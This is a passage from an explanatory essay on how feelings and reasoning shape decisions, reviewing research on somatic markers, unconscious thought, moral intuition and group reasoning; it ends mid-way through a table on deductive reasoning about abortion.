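The patients' poor play is harder to explain without somatic markers, since some of them knew which decks were bad. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients had trouble giving up a habit. Decks A and B look best at first, and a successful player has to stop using them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this idea by shuffling the cards so that A and B no longer had an early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. This is probably the most damaging result for the hypothesis, because someone who lacks somatic markers should have difficulty with the shuffled game too.

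In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that Maia and McClelland had misread the theory, whose main claim is that emotional signals help people decide, whatever they consciously know. Bechara and colleagues argued that the students who knew the better decks but didn't always choose them even support the theory, since they show that knowledge isn't enough. They added that a person needs a stop signal to give up a habit, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker.

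Maia and McClelland (2005) offer a simpler explanation for the students. Players who aren't yet certain about the decks should sometimes try the ones that look worse, to learn more about them. The ventromedial cortex could also send the signal to stop a habit without involving the body, because it connects directly to a deeper region that helps to select actions. Maia and McClelland accept that they haven't disproved the hypothesis, but say that no existing evidence requires it.

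The critics have the stronger argument about healthy players. The defenders are right that the patients did not act on what they knew, and any theory has to explain why. But if markers matter mainly when a person has to unlearn a first impression, they do much less than Damasio proposed. They might help the woman to stop believing in a firm that impressed her at the interview, but they wouldn't be what makes the choice between cities manageable.

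### Where the hypothesis stands

Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, call the hypothesis influential but still controversial. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which sweating before a choice had a small to moderate effect on how well people played. But most studies had averaged each player's responses over the whole game. The theory is about what a person feels just before a particular choice, and a high average may only show that the player was paying attention.

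Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues therefore reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 players, comparing each response with that player's own average. When players sweated one standard deviation more than usual, their odds of choosing a risky deck rose by 14%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 53%. The effect seemed limited to roughly the first 30 cards, although the change over time wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think this fits the theory, because the warning may come before players learn to heed it. That may be right, but if players can respond to a marker by either avoiding a deck or choosing it, the theory predicts very little until someone specifies when they will do each.

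The game is also a less exact instrument than it once seemed. Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025), in *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, note that the early studies used small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients. Several later studies found that people with damage elsewhere in the brain also play badly, and one found no difference between 15 patients with prefrontal damage and 30 healthy people. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, report that in 13 of 17 studies, people chose deck B as often as deck D. B loses money and D makes it, but both have only one penalty in ten cards, so many players may dislike frequent losses. These problems matter because, as Dunn and Lawrence wrote in an earlier review, the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from this game. In their 2005 reply,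 however, Bechara and colleagues said that the game only added to the main evidence, which came from the patients themselves, who had kept most of their intelligence but responded less emotionally than others. In experiments, these patients didn't react emotionally to what social stimuli implied.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotion is overwhelming, and describes Damasio's theory as an attempt to revive a weaker version of a nineteenth-century idea. Even if this is right, it counts only against the body's role. The brain could still attach value to options, and people could still decide badly when it fails to. There is decent evidence that emotion and decision-making are impaired together in some patients, but much weaker evidence that bodily feedback explains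 this.

### A balance of goals and feelings

Damasio's markers sort the options before reasoning begins, whereas the philosopher Paul Thagard thinks emotion is involved throughout the process. In *How to Make Decisions*, Thagard (2001) proposes that people settle on the combination of actions and goals that fits together best. An action fits a goal if it helps to achieve it, and two actions conflict if a person can't do both. Thagard's computer program DECO represents each action and goal as a unit in a network and lets the units strengthen or weaken one another until the network is stable.

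A small version of the job offer shows how this works. Suppose there are five links, with these illustrative strengths:

- Moving helps the woman's career: 4
- Staying protects the child's schooling: 3
- She cares about her career: 2
- She cares about the child's schooling: 5
- She can't both move and stay: 5

She has to accept or reject each action and each goal. A link between an action and a goal holds if she accepts both or rejects both, and the best combination is the one whose broken links have the lowest total weight. If she moves and still cares about both goals, she breaks the link between staying and schooling, which has a weight of 3. If she stays and gives up on her career goal, she breaks only the link that represents her caring about that goal, which has a weight of 2. Every other combination breaks links with a total weight of at least 4, so she stays.

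Now suppose she learns that the new school teaches the same syllabus, and the link between staying and schooling falls from 3 to 1. Moving then carries a penalty of 1 and staying still carries a penalty of 2, so she moves. Her new belief has changed her decision, as it could in an expected utility calculation. But that calculation doesn't change her utilities, whereas here she keeps or drops her career goal depending on which plan she adopts.

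Thagard then adds emotion in a second program, HOTCO (for "hot coherence"), where each unit also has a *valence*, a positive or negative feeling that spreads along the links. How much feeling reaches an option depends partly on how firmly the person believes the things connected with it. If she is sure that moving would mean more time with her sister, and she loves her sister, the move starts to feel attractive. Thagard compares this to expected utility, with confidence in place of probability and valence in place of utility, although his quantities needn't obey the same mathematical rules. The person is aware only of the result, a feeling of "yeah!" or "yuck!" about moving.

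Letting goals change during a decision is realistic, but it also leaves room for self-deception. A woman who badly wants to leave may come to care less about the exams because they get in her way, much as Phoebe Ellsworth looked for more pluses when her balance sheet didn't favour the option she wanted. To guard against this, Thagard recommends that people list their goals and options, check the evidence for their beliefs, and only then consult their feelings. He also recommends that they discuss the decision with others, because people more easily notice a craving distorting someone else's judgement than their own. The programs show that a process like this could produce a decision, but not that human brains work this way.

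### Feelings about the choice and feelings from elsewhere

Thagard's model includes all of a person's feelings, even those unrelated to the decision. The psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2015), in their review *Emotion and Decision Making*, call an emotion *integral* if it arises from the choice and *incidental* if it carries over from something else. The woman's fear about the move is integral. She may learn from it that she doubts the firm's promises, or that she cares more about living near her friends than she had admitted. Anger left over from a traffic jam is incidental and gives her no information about the job.

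Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but as incidental feelings they can have opposite effects on a decision. Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safer options, while angry people were more optimistic and took more risks. They attribute the difference to people feeling uncertain and powerless when afraid, but certain and in control when angry. So anger at the traffic jam might make the woman more likely to accept the job.

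In the classic demonstration of incidental feeling, from 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny and rainy days. People said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. If this remedy worked as well in general, people could correct for a feeling simply by asking where it came from. But Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later analyzed answers from over a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction, so the original result may not hold up.

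Having to answer to other people can also limit the influence of unrelated emotions. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock, people who had watched a film that made them angry gave harsher judgements in unrelated cases of negligence. The anger had less influence on those who expected to justify their decisions.

An integral emotion can also mislead. Lerner and colleagues give the example of people who are afraid of flying and drive instead, although driving is more dangerous. Their fear is about the flight, but it doesn't match the risk. The woman's fear of the move is a reason to find out exactly what she is afraid of and whether it is likely to happen.

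### Feeling first and reasons for others

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *social intuitionist model* combines the ideas that feelings guide judgement and that reasoning is social. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, which often involve emotion, and that people look for reasons afterwards. Suppose the woman's brother hears about the job and feels at once that it would be selfish to uproot a teenager. He then thinks of the exams and mentions them to her. Haidt thinks that if this changes her mind, it does so by giving her a new intuition, perhaps by making her picture her child alone in a strange classroom. She may also be swayed just by learning that her brother disapproves.

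In Haidt's model, people can also change their minds in private, either by reasoning to a judgement that goes against their intuition or by looking at the case from another side until a new intuition appears. Haidt thought both were uncommon and happened mainly when the first intuition was weak or intuitions conflicted. Mercier and Sperber likewise hold that people produce reasons mainly for others, but their theory covers all kinds of subjects, and its intuitions needn't involve feeling.

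Haidt's most famous evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, then remember that the pair used contraception and weren't hurt. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*. However, Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many people don't believe the act was risk-free. Someone who thinks the pair took a serious risk has a reason for condemning them, even if the interviewer won't accept it.

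Other support came from experiments in which unrelated disgust, such as from a bad smell, made people's moral judgements harsher. If feelings produce moral judgements, even an unrelated feeling should affect them. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined the available studies and found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This counts against the idea that any passing feeling can change a moral judgement, but less against the idea that disgust at an act leads people to condemn it.

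Critics of the model mainly argue that it underrates private reflection. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom (2003) pointed out that people can shape their own intuitions by choosing what to look at and how to think about it. The brother might make himself imagine the woman's life if she stayed, and no longer think her selfish.

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) tested private reflection with the story of Julie and Mark. They gave people either a strong or a weak argument that the pair had done nothing wrong. The strong one was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding, which contraception had ruled out in this case. The strong argument persuaded people no more than the weak one when they answered straight away, but among people who had to think for two minutes first, those given the strong argument were more accepting than those given the weak one. Since they did this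 thinking alone, private reflection must have helped them tell a good argument from a bad one. But the argument came from someone else, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have reached the same view unaided.

Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2012) came closer to showing that, because they gave people no argument. They asked some people to watch an upsetting film in a detached way that would weaken their emotional response. These people later relied less on intuition in their moral judgements than people who had watched it without that instruction. Karen Hussar and Paul Harris (2010) studied children between six and ten who had decided not to eat meat although their families did. The children mostly gave animal suffering as their reason. They had evidently not just absorbed the judgement of the people around them, although sympathy may have done more than reasoning to change their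 minds.

Haidt can accept all of this, because he allows for private reflection in his model and claims only that it is rare. Experiments that tell people to stop and think can't easily test that claim, because they show what reflection can do rather than how often people reflect without being asked. The model also gives a reason to expect more reflection in a decision like the woman's, because her intuitions about the job conflict with those about her child.

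## Whether feelings should settle small choices and reason large ones

Many people deal with the conflict between feeling and reasoning by following their feelings in small choices and reasoning about large ones. They eat whatever they feel like for lunch but make lists before they buy a house. On this view, the woman should order the soup that appeals to her and reason carefully about the job. The best argument for this view is that reasoning takes time and effort that a trivial choice seldom justifies.

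### The cost of thinking

Suppose someone choosing lunch feels like the tomato soup. If she compared all the dishes on the menu, she would have a 0.3 chance of switching to a better lunch, worth 2 more to her than the soup. On average she would gain 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the time and bother made her worse off by 1, she would lose more than she gained, so she should just order the soup. Now suppose she is choosing between two jobs, one worth 200 more to her than the other. If thinking gave her the same 0.3 chance of switching to the better one, she would gain 60 on average, so thinking would be worthwhile even if the time and bother made her worse off by 50.

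She can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. Suppose she loses 3 for each evening she spends on the decision. The first evening has a 0.2 chance of moving her to the better job, an expected gain of 40. The second adds a chance of 0.05, worth 10, and the third adds 0.01, worth only 2. She should stop after the second evening, even though the choice is a large one.

These sums depend on the difference between the options, which can be small even when the stakes are high, as when a patient chooses between two equally good surgeons. A small difference can also add up over repeated choices. If the woman eats at the same place 200 days a year and always orders the same thing, thinking about her order once could gain her 0.3 × 2 × 200 = 120.

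She can't know these numbers exactly before she starts thinking, and working them out takes effort. She needs a quick way to tell when a choice is worth thinking through. Its stakes are easy to see, so sorting by stakes is a good rule of thumb.

This argument has two weaknesses as a rule for when to trust reason over feeling. One is that the sums assumed that thinking never makes a choice worse. If thinking has a 0.2 chance of moving her from the worse option to the better one, but a 0.3 chance of moving her the other way, she loses on average a tenth of the difference between the options. That loss is 0.2 at lunch and 20 for the jobs, before counting her time, so when thinking does harm, higher stakes make the harm greater. Thinking can do harm when people reason their way to whatever is easiest to defend, as some of Simonson's beer buyers seem to have done.

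The sums also compare thinking with not thinking, rather than reason with feeling. Someone who doesn't want to think about lunch can follow a feeling, but can also order the usual or have what a friend is having. Someone who thinks hard about a job can still learn from her feelings about it. The high stakes give the woman a reason to think before she accepts the job, but that doesn't mean she should ignore what she feels.

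### Leaving the large choices to the unconscious

Sigmund Freud recommended almost the reverse. According to *Freud on major/minor decisions* (2026), when the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik asked him for advice on choosing a career, Freud replied that he had always found it useful to consider the pros and cons of minor decisions. But in vital matters, such as the choice of a partner or a profession, he said "the decision should come from the unconscious, from somewhere within ourselves".

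This advice is one man's memory of what another told him, so it is weak evidence. But seventy or eighty years later, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed something similar and tested it. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) begin *A Theory of Unconscious Thought* with a person who has accepted a job in a new city and has to choose a house. One house is bigger but more expensive, another has a beautiful garden, and a third is on a quiet street. After an hour with the broker, the buyer is confused. They suggest that the buyer stop thinking about the choice and leave it to unconscious thought.

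They use *unconscious thought* to mean thought about a problem while a person's attention is on something else. They argue that people can consciously hold only a few things in mind and so base their decisions on only one or two features, while the unconscious can combine many features into an overall impression. They cite estimates that consciousness handles 10 to 60 bits per second and the whole human system about 11 million. But about 10 million of those bits are visual, and the ability to process an image quickly doesn't show that the unconscious can weigh a house's garden against its mortgage.

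Their experiments are a better argument. In one, people read 12 facts about each of four Amsterdam flats, one of which was clearly the most desirable. Of those who then did a distracting task for a few minutes, 59% chose the best flat, compared with 47% of those who spent the time thinking and 36% of those who chose at once. Of those who had thought about the choice, 27% said they had judged the flats as a whole, compared with 56% of the distracted group.

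Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) made the theory famous in *On Making the Right Choice* by adding the claim that conscious thought is better for simple choices and unconscious thought for complex ones. They described four cars to students, using either 4 or 12 features for each. The best car had 75% good features and the worst had 25%. Some students then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. Those who thought about the cars usually found the best one when there were 4 features, but did badly when there were 12. Those who solved anagrams did about equally well in both cases.

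Dijksterhuis and colleagues also asked shoppers leaving two stores how much they had thought about what they bought, and phoned them a few weeks later to ask how satisfied they were. At a department store that sold mostly simple things such as clothes and kitchen accessories, the shoppers who had thought more were happier with their purchases. At IKEA, where people mostly bought furniture, those who had thought more were less happy.

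The samples were small, with only 27 shoppers from each store and 18 to 22 students in each group of the car experiment. The shoppers also decided for themselves how long to think. Someone may agonise over a sofa because none is quite right, and would then be less satisfied however they chose.

"Complex" in these studies means having many relevant features, which isn't the same as being important. Choosing a mobile phone contract can be complex but trivial, while a very important choice about surgery may come down to one risk and one benefit. Complexity and importance often go together, since expensive products in the research tended to have more features that people cared about (a correlation of 0.45). But even if Dijksterhuis were right about complex choices, it wouldn't follow that Freud was right about vital ones.

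### Attempts to repeat the finding

Other psychologists soon objected that the experiments were unfair to conscious thought. *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously* (2006) reproduces an exchange in the journal Science in which critics pointed out that the statements about the four cars were easy to confuse. People who spent four minutes going over them from memory could mix them up, whereas a real car buyer can write them down.

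Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2008), in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making*, ran a similar experiment with a third group who chose immediately. This group did at least as well as the distracted one, so people probably formed a good impression of the cars while reading about them and didn't need unconscious thought during the anagrams. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, tested 98 Australian students and found no clear advantage for unconscious thought. Acker also combined the results of 17 experiments and found little evidence of an advantage.

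Supporters of the theory replied in 2011 with a larger meta-analysis. They found a small overall benefit from distraction and argued that it depended on the conditions, including whether the distracting task was a word search or an anagram. Those differences could explain why some attempts to find the benefit had failed, but they could also appear by chance when researchers compare enough conditions.

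Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested these explanations against each other, using all the conditions that the supporters had found favourable. In Amsterdam, 399 psychology students each chose one of four cars and one of four flats. For each choice, they saw 48 facts for two and a half seconds each. The best option had 9 good features out of 12, two others had 6, and the worst had 3. The students thought about the options before one choice and did a word search for three minutes before the other.

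Participants chose the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after being distracted by a word search, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nieuwenstein and colleagues compared two hypotheses: that distraction has no effect, and that it has an effect of about the size its supporters had reported. In six earlier experiments by supporters, 62% of distracted people had chosen correctly, compared with 31% of those who deliberated. The new results were 7.83 times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had the reported effect. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 89%.

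They also combined 61 results from published experiments of this kind, including their own. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The 12 came from the smaller, less precise studies. On average, distraction improved choices by 0.15 of a standard deviation. But small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing, probably because researchers and journals are less likely to publish them. Once Nieuwenstein and colleagues corrected for this, the average fell to 0.018, which is practically nothing. The corrected estimate is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm, but not with the large benefit in the early experiments.

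Doctors aren't clearly an exception. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) notes that published attempts to show that they diagnose better after a distraction had given inconsistent results.

The students who thought about the cars and flats did no better than those who searched for words, so these results don't show that deliberation helps. When students could think for as long as they liked, they took 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer weren't more accurate. Both groups did much better than the 25% they would have got by guessing, so they had mostly made up their minds while they read. In the earlier sums, the chance of thinking improving the choice would be close to zero here, probably because the students had nothing new to think about and no notes to consult.

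The experiments also define the best option as the one with the most good features, each counting equally. A student who cared only about safety could sensibly choose a car with 6 good features, and the researchers would count that choice as wrong. In a substantial choice, the hard part is often deciding which features matter most. The woman has only a few things to weigh, but she has to decide how much her career and her child each matter.

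### Posters, jams and feelings about the options

Other research suggests that thinking about reasons can spoil a choice even when people have little to remember. According to Dijksterhuis and colleagues, a 1993 study by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and others found that people who chose one of five posters after careful thought were later less satisfied than people who had only looked at the posters briefly. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren summarise earlier experiments by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in which people judged jams and college courses. Those who had to analyse and write down their reasons judged less accurately than those who didn't, and they concentrated on a few features at the expense of others.

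A likely explanation is that some features are easier to put into words than others. People can easily say that a poster is funny or would match the sofa, but may struggle to say why another is pleasant to look at every morning. If they choose based on the reasons they can put into words, they may end up with a poster they don't much like.

These results support letting feelings settle which poster to buy, because a poster is good for someone if they enjoy looking at it, so their reaction to it is close to what matters. This reason doesn't depend on saving effort, since analysis that led people to the wrong poster would have been a bad idea even if it were effortless. Much the same is true of a large choice such as marriage, where enjoying the other person's company matters a great deal. That enjoyment is weaker evidence of whether the couple agree about having children, which they need to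 talk about.

Joseph Mikels and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when people attend to their feelings about the options. Oktar and Lombrozo cite the study in *Deciding to be Authentic*, among work suggesting that intuition can sometimes be a reliable basis for choice or tell people something about how satisfied they will be. The failure of the distraction experiments doesn't count against the study, because someone doing a word search isn't attending to their feelings about a flat. The woman could attend to her feelings about moving by spending a weekend in the new city and noticing how she feels there.

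### What people think they should do

In the first of six studies in *People's Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice*, Inbar, Cone and Gilovich (2010) tested whether people generally think important choices call for reason. They gave students 25 choices and asked how far a person should make each by intuition or by reason, on a scale from 1 (only intuition) to 9 (only reason). The typical rating was 3 for choosing a dessert and 9 for choosing which of two cities should get a toxic waste dump.

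Across all 25 choices, importance was a poor guide to the ratings, even though that pattern looks like sorting by stakes. The correlation between importance, as ranked by other people, and a preference for reason was only 0.28, which wasn't statistically significant. With so few choices, the true correlation could be zero or quite strong. Two other features predicted the ratings much better. People favoured reason when they thought there was an objective way to tell whether the choice had turned out well (0.89), and when they thought of it as something to do step by step (0.82).

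Inbar and colleagues explain this by *task cuing*. People think of reasoning as precise and step-by-step, so they use it for choices that look that way too. They also think of it as hard work, so they recommend it for complicated products such as cars and computers. Dijksterhuis recommended the opposite for these products.

A cue of this kind can affect what people do as well as what they recommend. In another of the studies, 41 students could win a freshly baked cookie if the experimenter drew a blue piece from a jar. One jar had 1 blue piece out of 10, and the other had 9 out of 100. The first jar gives a better chance of drawing blue, although the larger number of blue pieces in the second is tempting. When the draw alone decided who won, 38% chose the first jar, compared with 70% when the researchers presented the draw as the first of three steps towards the cookie. Inbar and colleagues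 advise caution because the experimenter had more or less guessed the hypothesis.

The pattern of preferences is clearest in a 2015 study by Thorsten Pachur and Melanie Spaar, which Oktar and Lombrozo describe. People said they relied heavily on intuition when choosing clothes and romantic partners, and on deliberation when choosing electronics and medical treatments. Each list includes a fairly small choice and a very large one.

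Oktar and Lombrozo wanted to know why people leave a matter as serious as love to intuition. They begin with Charles Darwin, who wrote a list of reasons for and against marrying. He put "charms of music and female chit-chat" in favour and "less money for books" against. Many modern readers find this list funny, but they wouldn't find a similar list about a pension funny.

One possible reason is commitment. Emma Wedgwood, whom Darwin married, might have felt safer with a declaration of love than with a calculation he could redo later. Thinking about a choice can also offend others, who may judge a person for needing to think about it. In a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, a hospital administrator could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on other needs. People were more outraged when the administrator chose to save the boy after long thought than when he did so quickly.

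The other possible reason is authenticity, or being true to oneself. In five experiments with between 177 and 654 people each, Oktar and Lombrozo found more support for this reason. People drew conclusions about both commitment and authenticity from how someone decided, but only their conclusions about authenticity varied across kinds of choice in the same way as their advice to use intuition. Changing how important authenticity was in a choice also changed people's views on how much to rely on intuition and whether to take expert advice.

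This shows what people believe about intuition, and they could be wrong. A person's first reaction may come from an advertisement or a bad night's sleep, while a conclusion they reach after a month's thought may express what they care about most. Darwin's list arguably reflected his character very well. The belief is partly right, though, because a feeling can be part of what makes a choice good as well as evidence about it. If a man marries a woman only because she came out ahead on his list, the marriage lacks something that most people want from a marriage but don't look for in a pension, even if his forecast of their life together is correct.

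The philosopher L. A. Paul makes a related point about having children. An expert might be able to tell someone which choice would be best for them, but they wouldn't come to understand why by relying on the expert. This is a reason to be personally involved in a choice more than a reason to trust intuition, since thinking is also a way of being involved.

### The good name of deliberation

Outside matters of love and taste, people admire those who think things through. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) report 13 studies in which participants read short descriptions of people who solved complex reasoning problems either by following their intuition or by reflecting at length. The descriptions gave these people's past accuracy as very high or very low, or left it out. Participants rated the reflective person as the better reasoner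 in every case, including when both had the same record.

In one study, participants could bet on who would solve a problem and win an extra pound if they were right. They had four people to choose from, and 76.8% chose the accurate one who reflected, while 21.6% chose the accurate one who used intuition. Since both were described only as "very high" in accuracy, the bettors may have suspected that the reflective person was a little better. But in another study, both were given the same accuracy score of 95%, and participants still rated the reflective person higher.

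The preference also appeared when participants had to answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern, so their respect for deliberation itself seems largely intuitive. Two versions of ChatGPT gave similar ratings, which De Neys and Raoelison take as a sign that the preference is common in the language people use.

If two people are right equally often, it makes little sense to trust the slower one more, especially since the faster one has saved some effort. The preference for slower thinkers may be a useful habit for judging strangers whose record is unknown, which people then apply even when they know the record. It also gives advisers a reason to look thoughtful. De Neys and Raoelison doubt that it extends to romance, taste in music, or very easy questions such as 5 + 5, where having to reflect at length doesn't make someone seem wise.

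People also distinguish between kinds of deliberation. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) describes a city official planning new housing. Most people would call her rational when she compares costs and benefits to find the best site, and reasonable when she meets protesting residents, weighs their concerns and changes the plan. Grossmann and colleagues found that people see both as thoughtful, so "reasonable" doesn't just mean "emotional". People associate "rational" with logic and rules, and "reasonable" with understanding and attention to the particular case.

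In one study by Grossmann and colleagues, 284 people chose between a rational and a reasonable person for 11 roles. They tended to want a rational army captain, investment banker and family doctor, but a reasonable school principal, parent and romantic partner. They thought every role needed a fair amount of both. An army captain and a parent both make decisions that can ruin lives, so the size of the decisions doesn't explain the difference. The researchers think people want rationality for well-defined problems, where the relevant facts and the rules for combining them are known, and reasonableness where values conflict and there is no formula for weighing them.

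By this standard, the woman could calculate well and still reason about the job in the wrong way. Her expected utility calculation is rational in the popular sense. But if her partner says the move would mean giving up a choir they have sung in for fifteen years, she can't look up how many points to deduct. A reasonable person would ask what the choir means to the partner and whether anything could replace it, which takes as much thought as the calculation.

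### Whether size is the right dividing line

People's beliefs about intuition don't establish when it works. Inbar and colleagues cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth for the principle that people can trust an intuition only if they formed it in an informative environment. Intuition improves when people make many similar choices, soon learn how each one turned out, and see a fair sample of cases. Someone who has watched hundreds of crime dramas may feel strongly that a certain kind of person is dangerous, but the dramas are not a fair sample. That feeling can be just as strong as one that comes from real experience, so its strength doesn't show whether it is right.

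Another psychologist, Kenneth Hammond, held that the way of thinking should suit the task. Intuition suits tasks with many overlapping, unreliable cues, no formula for combining them and little time. Analysis suits tasks with a few separate numerical cues. Hammond and colleagues found in 1987 that people did best when their way of thinking matched the task. Neither Hogarth's principle nor Hammond's includes the size of the stakes.

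Some very large choices go well without much weighing of pros and cons. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren mention emergency doctors, who diagnose chest pain best when they consider only four signs, even though a patient's life may depend on the answer. This works because they are the right four signs. If the doctors had picked four at random, ignoring the others would be dangerous.

The size of a choice still matters, because people tend to have less experience with large choices. They choose hundreds of lunches and find out within minutes whether they were good. They choose a career or a spouse only a few times, wait years for the result, and never see how the other choice would have gone. Their intuitions are therefore likely to be least reliable in the choices that matter most. This is a better reason than the effort of thinking for not simply following a feeling in a large choice.

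The same lack of experience affects reasoning. When the woman put the chance of a good move at 0.6, she had no record of similar moves to count, so the number was itself a kind of hunch, and multiplying it by 90 didn't make it more reliable.

Different parts of the decision may also need different methods. She can use arithmetic to check whether the higher salary covers the higher rent, and her feelings about it are worth very little. It is harder to calculate whether her new manager is honest, but if she has worked for eight managers and found out what each was like, her unease after the interview deserves some weight. She has no such experience of teenagers who change schools two years before their exams. A teacher who has seen thirty of them arrive and followed how they did may judge such a move much better by intuition than she could by reasoning.

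## Whether people reason better together than alone

The teacher can help the woman because the teacher has seen how other pupils coped. The woman's partner lacks that experience but may still spot a mistake in her reasoning. Psychologists have mostly used puzzles to study this second kind of help, because a puzzle has a right answer and they can tell who has found it.

A group can do better than its average member and still do worse than its best one. It can also beat its average member without gaining anything from discussion, because the same people might have done just as well if they had voted without talking. People who say that groups reason better often don't say which comparison they mean.

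### The four-card task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known of these puzzles in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether all four follow the rule?

Most people choose the A and the 4, or only the A. The correct answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to go with even numbers. The K doesn't matter either, since the rule doesn't cover consonants.

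In *Collaborative Reasoning*, David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave a version of this task to 32 students working alone and to 20 small groups that discussed it. Of the students working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the groups.

The obvious explanation is *truth wins*, the pattern in which a group adopts the right answer if at least one member has it. But there weren't enough solvers for this. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is

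1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38

Even if every solver had convinced the rest of their group, only 38% of groups of five would have succeeded. A majority vote without discussion would have succeeded in about 0.6% of groups, because it requires at least three of the five members to have the right answer.

Some groups must therefore have found an answer that none of their members had beforehand. Suppose one person chooses only the A, and another chooses the A, the 4 and the 7. The first can explain why the 4 is useless and the second why the 7 matters, so together they can reach the correct answer. This appears to be common. In DeliData, a public collection of 500 online group discussions of the task, the group found a better solution than its members had found alone in 64% of the discussions. Among the groups that ended with the correct answer, 43.8% had no member who had solved the task beforehand.

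The gap in the 1998 study is probably larger than usual, though. Only three of the 32 individuals were right, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) summarises two later studies that found smaller gaps. In one, 9% of individuals and 50% of groups were right. In the other, a Japanese study, 20% of individuals and 63% of groups were right. If 20% of people can solve the task alone, a group of five will contain at least one solver 67% of the time, so "truth wins" could account for the whole Japanese result. Discussion clearly helps with this task, but it is less clear how often it produces an answer that no one in the group already had.

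### Arguments or confidence

Groups might settle on the correct answer because the people who hold it have better arguments, or only because those people sound more confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate these explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In their main puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

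The answer is yes, though most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Paul is a married person looking at her.

In one experiment, 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer read a short argument for the right one, which they believed another participant had written. Tone of voice couldn't sway them, since they only read the argument, but 39% changed their minds, and nearly all of these could then explain the right answer. None of the 19 people who had been right changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were no less likely to give it up than people who had been less sure.

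To test whether the argument had worked because it sounded clever, the researchers showed it to other people with a slightly different question, which asked whether a married person is looking at another married person. The correct answer to this question is "can't tell", and the argument doesn't work. Of the 26 people who had answered correctly, only one changed their answer after seeing the argument.

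The researchers then had students discuss the original puzzle face to face. Alone, 22% of the students had solved it, and after discussion 63% were in groups that gave the right answer. Eleven of the 22 groups had at least one member who had been right beforehand. All 11 got it right, although in four of them the most confident member was someone else. Three of the other 11 groups also found the answer. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new versions by themselves, which means many had understood the argument and hadn't just deferred to whoever gave it.

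The score for "truth wins" is perfect only if we leave out one group that contained a solver but still answered "can't tell". Its members had argued that a widow or someone in a civil union might count as neither married nor unmarried. Their objection was reasonable, and counting the group as a failure would only lower the score to 11 out of 12.

Trouche and colleagues found an exception among ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic puzzles, the correct answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 group discussions where a child had it. On a version of the horse-trading puzzle, in which people wrongly subtract the $10 the trader seems to lose, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and groups often went with the most confident child. The children who were right had done the sum properly, but that may not have helped them explain what was wrong with the other answer. A good argument seems to prevail over confidence when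 listeners can see for themselves that the argument is sound and their own answer is wrong.

### Arguments about things people believe

Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, compared groups with individuals on topics people already have beliefs about. Argentine psychology students read eight short arguments and judged whether each conclusion followed from the premises, first alone and then in small groups. One set of 115 students judged arguments about everyday facts, and another set of 111 judged arguments about abortion. The table shows the share of correct answers. A conclusion counts as "believable" if people think it is true or, for abortion, if it fits the student's own opinion.

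| Argument | Facts, alone | Facts, group | Abortion, alone | Abortion, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
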